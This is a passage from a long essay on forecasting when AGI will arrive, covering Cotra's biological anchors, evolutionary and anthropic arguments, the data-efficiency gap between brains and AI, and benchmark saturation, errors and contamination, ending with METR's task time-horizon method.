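Cotra made a version of this second argument herself in 2020. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10²³ FLOP, could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others. The adjustment made her forecast later, but she concluded that AI needed more computation, not that it needed something else.

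The absence of AGI so far is equally likely under these two conclusions, whether AGI requires 10³⁴ FLOP or the missing ingredient is something other than computation. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and the observation only rules out the hypothesis that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough.

The effect of ruling out the lifetime anchor depends on how much weight a forecaster gave it. Cotra gave it 5%, so removing it and rescaling her other weights raises "none of these is enough" from 10% to only 10.5%. A forecaster who gave the lifetime anchor 50%, the other five anchors 40% between them, and "none" 10% would double "none" to 20%. That is a substantial change, but this forecaster should still give the five larger anchors 80% between them, four times the weight on "none".

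A forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes the two views to favour "something else is missing". If computation is the main requirement, AI should keep improving as training runs grow; otherwise, improvement should stall at some point. It has not stalled so far, and Alexander's review finds that the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held since 2020. This counts against the long-timelines reading, though perhaps only weakly, because AI could keep improving at many things without ever acquiring a particular ability that AGI needs.

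The case for short timelines also has a gap. Ten cheap chips could match Carlsmith's estimate in 2020, so having enough hardware to *run* a mind implies little about when AGI will arrive. The claim that there is enough hardware to *train* one is stronger, but it holds only if a single training run can do what a child's brain does with a head start from evolution. The size of that head start is a separate dispute.

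### A bound or a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much a computer would need. In his view, Moravec had wrongly assumed that a known amount of computation would produce a known result. Cotra added training to the calculation, but Yudkowsky thought she repeated the mistake, because the first AGI might use a method to which none of her quantities applied. He also pointed out that AI forecasters tend to choose dates about 30 years away, as Cotra did with 2050.

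Yudkowsky thought the anchors were worthless, but his timelines were shorter than Cotra's. He had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He expected researchers to find better methods than those of 2020 long before anyone could afford a brain-sized training run with the 2020 methods.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim the report did not make. He had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model was useful for setting limits. He reasoned that by the time people can afford one very expensive route to transformative AI, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. The date when that route becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound, and a better method could only make transformative AI arrive sooner. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060,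 but he said the model gave people with shorter timelines no positive reason to change their minds.

Read this way, the anchors are good evidence against the view that AGI is centuries away, but hardly any evidence against the view that it will arrive next year. Many disputes about the anchors seem to arise because people use them to argue against the second view.

Yudkowsky answered that even an upper bound assumes the compute-heavy route works. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky has been more right on this point, since AI has come very far by scaling and refining that design. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive sooner, however, looks more accurate than Cotra's median date. As Alexander observes, Yudkowsky thought AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because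 something would replace it, and the first seems to be happening.

### Where the 2050 median went wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, and most forecasts she would now compare it with are earlier still. Alexander's review attributes the error mainly to effective compute growing faster than expected. The review relies on a 2025 report card in which John Crox checked a successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who designed the successor, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

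The difference compounds. An illustrative gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from the largest training runs of 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor, closes in:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives a date of about 2042 and the second about 2032. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the projected date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to around 2030 only when he also used a new estimate of how much AI research 2024 systems could automate, which lowered the requirement.

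Most of the shortfall came from algorithms. By the review's figures, Cotra expected them to improve by 30% a year and they improved by 200%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two rates. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for something that doesn't exist yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, unsolved tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

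The 3.6 figure needs some caution. The review also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in raw computation, while Cotra's doubling times for the years after 2025 imply growth by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.6 a year, so the review may understate her error. It also gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, where her report has 10⁴¹, but this hardly affects the result because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor leaves the median almost unchanged.

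Critics focused much of their attention on the stranger anchors, such as the worms, but some saw the real weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two loosely estimated numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra was overconfident because she had treated growth rates as fixed values. She had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

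Superforecasters did no better with the growth terms. In a 2022 tournament, they predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model, and Hadshar put their answers into it while keeping Cotra's anchors. The assumptions about the brain stayed the same, but the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They did expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. But they forecast that spending on the largest run would be $35 million in 2024, and companies had already passed that by 2023.

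That rate may not last. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 came from longer training runs, and it thinks runs may stop getting longer in 2027. In the twelve-order example, growth of 10.7-fold a year would leave about five orders of magnitude to go at the end of 2026. If growth then fell to 3.6-fold a year, AGI would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2032.

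Apart from Crox's second change, these corrections concern how fast AI approaches the computing power required for AGI. Nobody has tested Cotra's estimate of that requirement, and nobody can until AGI arrives or AI training exceeds all her anchors without producing it. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates alone. He considers the corrected model nearly successful because that date matches what forecasters now believe, but those forecasters could be wrong.

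Forecasters can, however, decide now what they would conclude if AI passed the medium-horizon anchor, perhaps in the early 2030s, and there was still no AGI. If each anchor is treated as an exact threshold, that would eliminate four of the six, which together hold 65% of Cotra's weight. The probability that none of the anchors is enough would rise from 10% to 29%, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors would share the other 71%. On Cotra's weights, the more likely explanation would therefore still be that AI simply needed more computation.

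## Evolution and the way brains learn

Cotra gets her highest anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, by assuming that engineers would have to repeat all the work evolution did on nervous systems. Others use evolution to argue that AGI should be fairly easy to build, because a process with no foresight has already produced intelligence once.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec made this argument in the 1970s by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Two researchers on the long-term future of AI, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break a general version into four premises:

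1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably manage it before long.

The third premise relies on engineers being better than evolution at solving problems. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that help an animal reproduce, whereas people can plan ahead and use theories. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. He treats the difficulty for evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty for people. Still, optimism about AI engineers needs evidence that the history of animals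 cannot provide.

An argument for long timelines starts from the same history. It took hundreds of millions of years, and a vast number of animals, to get from the first nervous systems to people. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to rerun that process on computers. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and fitting a billion years into one year of computing multiplies the total by a billion:

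10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and they thought another century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

But much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. A lot of it went into contests between immune systems and parasites, for example. Engineers who selected for intelligence directly would avoid that waste, and Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With so much uncertainty, the calculation hardly constrains a forecast. The calculation also matters only if engineers have to copy evolution's method, and AI companies mostly use other methods.

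### What every civilisation would see

Shulman and Bostrom mainly object to the seemingly obvious second premise. They imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Even then, anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves would live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places that contain observers.

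Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats, which people could have existed without. Suppose one theory implies that sonar evolves on 90% of planets with civilisations, and another implies 1%. Finding sonar on Earth favours the first theory by 90 to 1. But every planet with a civilisation has intelligence, so finding intelligence on Earth doesn't seem to favour a theory that it evolves easily over a theory that it rarely evolves. As with Good's black crow, how strongly an observation supports a theory depends on how the observer came to make it.

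Philosophers disagree about whether the ratio is 1. Shulman and Bostrom use a story about a coin to explain the two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people all know the set-up, but they can't see the other rooms or, at first, their own room number.

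Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, each person should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers of some kind, such as everyone in the rooms. Before she learns her room number, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms, she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred would be after tails.

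Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Similarly, if a radio station phones one random listener after heads and a hundred after tails, anyone who gets a call should suspect tails. The person in the coin story should therefore begin by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms brings her back to even odds.

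Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the relevant observers are evolved civilisations, the fact that we evolved does not show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as there would be if it were hard. Even if all the biological evidence favoured the hypothesis that it is hard by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the Self-Indication Assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against one cent that this hypothesis is false.

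Many people find it suspicious that a rule about counting observers can settle a question in biology. The rule also has the stranger implication that someone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like her must become certain that she lives in one. People who reject the rule for these reasons have to look at the biological record instead.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

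The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors. It does not explain clever animals in other lineages, so these animals are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Our ancestors split from those of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

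This convergent evolution counts against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities took extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier, since all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor and, as far as anyone knows, nervous systems evolved only once. The brains of crows and octopuses might also work in ways that can't develop much further. And no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first and driving their closest relatives extinct.

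The timing of evolution gives weaker evidence. Intelligence arrived late on Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that there is no reason to expect the time evolution typically takes to produce intelligence to be close to a planet's lifetime. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. Since we appeared late, it is probably much longer, and we are one of the rare exceptions.

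Carter's model also limits how much luck was involved. Call a step in evolution hard if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. Taking 5.6 billion years as the habitable period, the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is:

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

The probability is 80% for one hard step, about 22% for seven and about 1% for twenty. It is therefore unlikely that our history included dozens of hard steps, or that more than one occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If great luck was involved, most of it probably came long before brains like ours existed, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI engineers don't need to repeat.

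Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells and animals, and that humans arose fairly quickly once conditions allowed. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*, Mills says the transitions leading to us "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time".

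If that is right, much of the long wait was for the planet to change, and the hundreds of millions of years make brains seem harder to design than they are. But the proposal also undermines the limit on hard steps, which assumes that each step has the same chance of happening in every period.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the biological record gives the second premise perhaps moderate support under the Self-Sampling Assumption. This counts against the view that human-level AI may be practically impossible, but few people in the current debate hold that view. A forecaster with a median of 2050 can accept all four premises. To choose between 2030 and 2050, she would need to know how much faster engineering is than evolution, and the biological record doesn't show that.

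### Birds and planes

People with long timelines also point to the brain, which is complex, efficient and still poorly understood. It grows new neurons, recovers from damage and seems to learn by different rules from artificial networks. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argued that such features are almost no evidence that AGI is far off.

If AGI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, our brains would still look much as they do now. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so natural selection would still favour a compact and intricate one. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more experience to learn from but also more chances to be eaten, so animals would still need instincts. Since we would see a complex and efficient brain whether AGI was easy or hard to build, the likelihood ratio for this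 evidence is close to 1.

Kokotajlo compares this to the prospects for flying machines in the late 1800s. A sceptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring for miles without flapping. Aeroplanes turned out not to need most of them. According to figures on old engines that an assistant collected for Kokotajlo, powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He infers that progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, even though the Wright brothers' skill made them the first to achieve it.

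The analogous prediction is that AGI will arrive within a few years of when someone can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. Training runs have already used far more computation than a brain does in a lifetime, but the largest models probably still have fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than a brain has synapses. So the prediction has not failed yet, but it is becoming easier to test.

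Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence. He thinks it would be strong evidence for short timelines if it were typical of attempts to build something that nature already has, and he wanted someone to check whether it is. It may not be typical. Flight depended heavily on one quantity that engineers could measure, and nobody has shown that intelligence does. Flight is also a famous success, and people looking for precedents tend to remember famous successes.

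Robots are a less encouraging precedent than flight. Motors have been stronger than muscles for generations, but Dwarkesh Patel noted in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that robots still can't do complex, open-ended physical work, even after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. Someone who thought motor strength was the key variable would have expected capable household robots many decades ago. The flight analogy works only if the forecaster has picked the right variable, and a forecaster in 1900 could not have been sure which one that was.

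Kokotajlo does accept some arguments from what brains can do, but a person who cites a feature of the brain needs to show that AGI requires it and that engineers won't work out how to reproduce it soon after they can build large enough systems and train them for long enough. In the case of flight, energy efficiency would have failed the first condition, because planes work despite using far more energy than birds. Planes did need steering, but it would have failed the second condition because inventors soon worked out how to do it.

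### Learning from less data

Kokotajlo's own example of a feature that might meet both conditions is data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He puts the difference at close to a millionfold. People also keep learning at work, an ability researchers call continual learning, whereas a standard AI model stops learning when its training ends.

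Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists both abilities among six basic problems on which language models have made no progress. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, which had to study 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, or about 18 years of continuous play, before it could start improving by playing against itself. Bouchard concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that nobody can say whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

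Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds the same shortfall alarming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain proves a much better learning algorithm exists. He reasons that the algorithm must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming and rockets. Byrnes expects that once someone finds the algorithm, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train AGI, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence may take no more than 30 person-years of research.

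The two forecasts overlap. Byrnes gives "probably 5–25 years" for AGI, counting from June 2025, while Bouchard thinks it won't come in the next five or ten. When another writer contrasted the two positions, Byrnes replied that they sounded very compatible. Byrnes and Bouchard mainly disagree about what would happen once someone found the missing idea. Byrnes thinks it could produce superintelligence with little warning, so he worries about it now.

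The gap between how well brains and current AI systems learn isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive. The brain showed that a better algorithm was possible just as clearly in 1950 as it does today, so it doesn't indicate that anyone is close to finding one. But decades of failure don't show that the discovery is far off. Byrnes points out that many mathematical proofs look simple once found, even if they were hard to find.

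### How much of the gap is real

Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) that Byrnes and Bouchard are both mistaken, because most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. An AI that starts from nothing has to learn all that as well.

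Knoche cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys were no longer recognizable. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the altered version. In a similar game, most of these changes had little effect on an AI that learned by curiosity, since it had no prior knowledge of what ladders were for. Much of people's speed in the original game evidently came from what they already knew.

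Children also take in a great deal besides words. Knoche estimates from measurements of the retina that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in a leading AI company's text. Patel thinks all the senses together supply only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Knoche counts four bits per token, which makes his estimate 600 trillion tokens, at least several hundred times Patel's. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, which suggests that Knoche's figure is too high, but there is no agreed way to count the information a child sees.

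Patel's better reply, which does not depend on counting, is that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss most of this information yet are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes made the same point in response to Knoche. The amount of visual data therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason people learn so well.

A further explanation is size. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, while Knoche uses a rumoured figure of 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. Patel answers with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

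prediction error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a company divides its computation optimally between size and data, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large model would remove the N term, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the model worse. The company could then cut its data by a factor of:

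1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, so if the formula still holds for models far larger than those it was fitted to, size alone cannot explain a gap of thousands or more. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

Size may matter more for self-driving cars, where the AI has to fit in the vehicle. Knoche calculates that a Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Byrnes doubts that size is the main obstacle. He says no existing algorithm could learn to drive well in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds and watching videos. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. An experiment could settle that dispute, but it would be expensive.

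The existing method is EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict how a game will respond and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly where rewards were rare, scoring about 100 points in *Private Eye*, compared with about 70,000 for people. A related system, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised inside its own model of the game.

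Knoche takes these results to mean that AI companies can close much of the remaining gap with known techniques, though usually by using more computation for each example. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as practice. A person who rehearses a chess game in her head uses time she could have spent learning something new, so a system that rehearses millions of games has not matched her efficiency.

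Patel's strongest evidence comes from what happens after the first round of training. By then a language model has read trillions of tokens and should have the background knowledge it needs, so Knoche's point about unfair comparisons no longer applies. Yet companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, including polishing a Word document, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. This suggests that part of the gap is real, even if the millionfold figure greatly exaggerates it.

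### Whether AGI has to learn as people do

By Kokotajlo's test, the remaining gap is evidence for long timelines only if AGI requires better data efficiency and researchers will be slow to achieve it.

AI does not seem to need humanlike data efficiency for many jobs. A company can train a model once, at enormous expense, then use it in billions of conversations. Knoche thinks AI could automate jobs quickly even if it always remained a hundred times less data-efficient than people. Patel agrees about common tasks but thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, involve new problems every day that no company could train for in advance. In June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, though he has since shortened his timeline.

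So whether the first condition holds depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder could probably manage with inefficient learning, since companies can generate programming exercises and check the answers cheaply. AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, is more demanding because that work includes managing a company through an unprecedented crisis. Kokotajlo sketched an argument of this kind in 2021, saying that by the time an AI had gathered enough experience of such work, the world would have changed and the AI's mistakes would have been expensive. He found the argument good but was not persuaded, partly because he had not checked its claims.

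The second condition is harder to judge. Patel isn't sure that models have become much more data-efficient in training over the past few years, rather than just getting more and better data. But in *More open questions*, he notes that they learn very efficiently from information given to them during a session. A model can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use the tool correctly. Today's models normally lose that knowledge when the session ends, so the harder problem may be making it last.

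Some prominent researchers think that problem is solvable. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in AI, founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton considers networks' tendency to forget old skills as they learn new ones "totally curable". As a founder of the company, Sutton has a commercial interest in saying so. He also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence.

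Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, likewise lists breakthroughs that AI still needs while expecting AGI fairly soon. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this incongruent because he does not seem sure his list is complete. His view makes more sense if AI will help find the breakthroughs. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. Someone who expects that to work can accept everything Bouchard says about current models and still have a short timeline.

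A forecaster who is unsure about the plan should treat slow progress on data efficiency as modest evidence for a long timeline. Suppose she thinks there was a 70% chance of seeing so little progress by now if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 90% chance if it will arrive after 2040. If she began at even odds between the two, her probability for the earlier date should fall to 44%. The effect is small partly because, as Knoche points out, companies had little reason to use data efficiently while new text was plentiful. Bouchard thinks the supply is nearly exhausted. If so, companies will have to try harder to improve data efficiency, and failure would be stronger evidence for a long timeline. If she thought another two years without progress had a 20% chance of happening given the earlier date and a 70% chance given the later one, seeing them should lower her probability for the earlier date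 from 44% to 18%.

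## Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can finish

Benchmarks test AI systems themselves, while brains and evolution provide only indirect evidence about AI. Forecasters still draw opposite conclusions from the scores because they disagree about what the tests measure and how far the results apply to ordinary work.

### How benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of marking the answers, and a system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, is typical. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the description of the issue and the code from before it was resolved, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench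 Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Scores on most benchmarks eventually bunch near the top. They can't exceed 100%, and designers tend to leave out problems that are far too easy or far too hard for existing systems, so a system that solves most of a benchmark may soon solve nearly all of it. Some problems also have faulty answer keys, which puts the real maximum below 100%.

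FrontierMath is a set of several hundred research-level mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. Every model scored below 2% when it launched in November 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The benchmark changed between those two scores. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an audit by Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026, and scores generally rose while the ranking of models hardly changed, so part of the jump from 40% to 94% probably came from better answer keys. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, no model could have scored above 58% on the original.

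Before the audit, Epoch AI thought errors were much less common. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which Epoch considered conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of that 20% may have looked unsolvable only because the recorded answers were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar hidden limit on scores. In the six months before February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could be read as a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. With about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems faulty, a system relying on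 skill alone could not have scored much above 84%.

People had already used the shortfall as evidence of slow progress. In August 2025, Aaron Staley commented on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the best score was about 75%, while *AI 2027* had forecast 85% by the end of that month. That forecast was slightly above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies, so missing it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

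OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test problems or solutions had leaked into models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a feature from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and said the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

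OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient, if it guesses an unstated requirement, or if it has seen the solution before.

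### Short and long readings of saturation

People who expect AGI soon point to how quickly AI improves on new benchmarks. Experts wrote FrontierMath to be extremely hard for AI, and it stayed that way for less than two years. If AI's abilities are growing faster than people can write tests for them, AI may soon match skilled people at anything a test can cover.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argues that test designers choose problems that AI can solve. Companies use benchmarks mainly to compare models, so nobody has much reason to build one on which every model scores zero. Software also has to mark the answers, so benchmarks leave out most of the intellectual work that people do. Bouchard suggested some tests that AI would fail, including picking stocks that beat the market, playing a video game released that week and making a new scientific discovery. AI has since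 proved many open conjectures in mathematics, so the last example no longer works, although computers can check answers in mathematics.

Steven Byrnes replied that Bouchard was far too confident, even if language models turn out to be a dead end. He argued that in 2018 language models were the subject of a paper or two and leading AI systems could not pass an eighth-grade science test, yet seven years later language models could pass doctoral exams in every field. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress in seven years might not be enough to reach AGI.

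Contamination is the easiest part of this dispute to settle, because a benchmark's owner can keep problems secret. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), Epoch published only 10 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers and 2 of the 50 in its hardest tier, and normally reports scores on the rest. Some people were suspicious of the results because OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 led the hardest tier in June 2026 with about 88%, so leaked answers are a poor explanation for the high scores.

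This is good evidence that AI can solve hard mathematics problems with known answers, but a secret mathematics test can't show whether the same system could run a hospital department. To judge that, a forecaster needs to know whether scores on very different tests rise together. They generally do, and Epoch combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as an IQ score combines several subtests.

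Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that this agreement is as informative as it looks. People design benchmarks around the models that exist at the time, so the tests are not independent of the systems they measure. Progress appeared to speed up in 2024 on both Epoch's index and METR's measure of task length. Lewis thinks a flaw shared by both measures might explain this, in which case neither confirms the other. AI companies can also train for many kinds of test at once. Higher scores on tasks that nobody trained for would be more convincing, but the evidence on those is mixed so far.

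In the earlier example, a forecaster updated toward late AGI if she thought there was less than a one-third chance that the benchmark measured general ability. Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret might not raise a sceptic's estimate above one-third, because Bouchard's main complaint is about what the test leaves out.

### Why 2% to 4% is a large step

Todd says he underestimated AI partly because he thought about scores in percentage points. He now argues that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 20%, because the system solves twice as many problems in both cases. Someone who sees the first rise as only two points will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%.

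A benchmark score can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) can keep doubling.

| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 96% to 98% | 24 | 49 | 2.0 |

If the odds of a correct answer double at regular intervals, a score needs four doublings to rise from 2% to 25% but only three more to pass 70%. Steady progress therefore looks like a flat line, then a sudden rise, then a plateau. FrontierMath fits this pattern fairly well. The odds doubled about every two and a half months from its launch to the end of 2025, and about every two months from then until September 2026. Most of the apparent surge in 2026 was a fairly steady trend crossing the middle of the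 scale, and the corrected answer keys could account for the rest.

Equal steps in the odds may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. If a student's chance of beating you on a mathematics test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%, the odds rise by the same factor each time, but the student may not have gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The odds can help predict when a benchmark will saturate, but not how much closer AGI will be when it does.

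### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, which later studied the speed-up at Anthropic, wanted a scale with no maximum. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) it proposed rating tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170, and METR has since enlarged it.
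2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software marks the results.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
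5. METR plots each leading model's result against its release date and measures how long the result takes to double.

The curve in the fourth step has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes people, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

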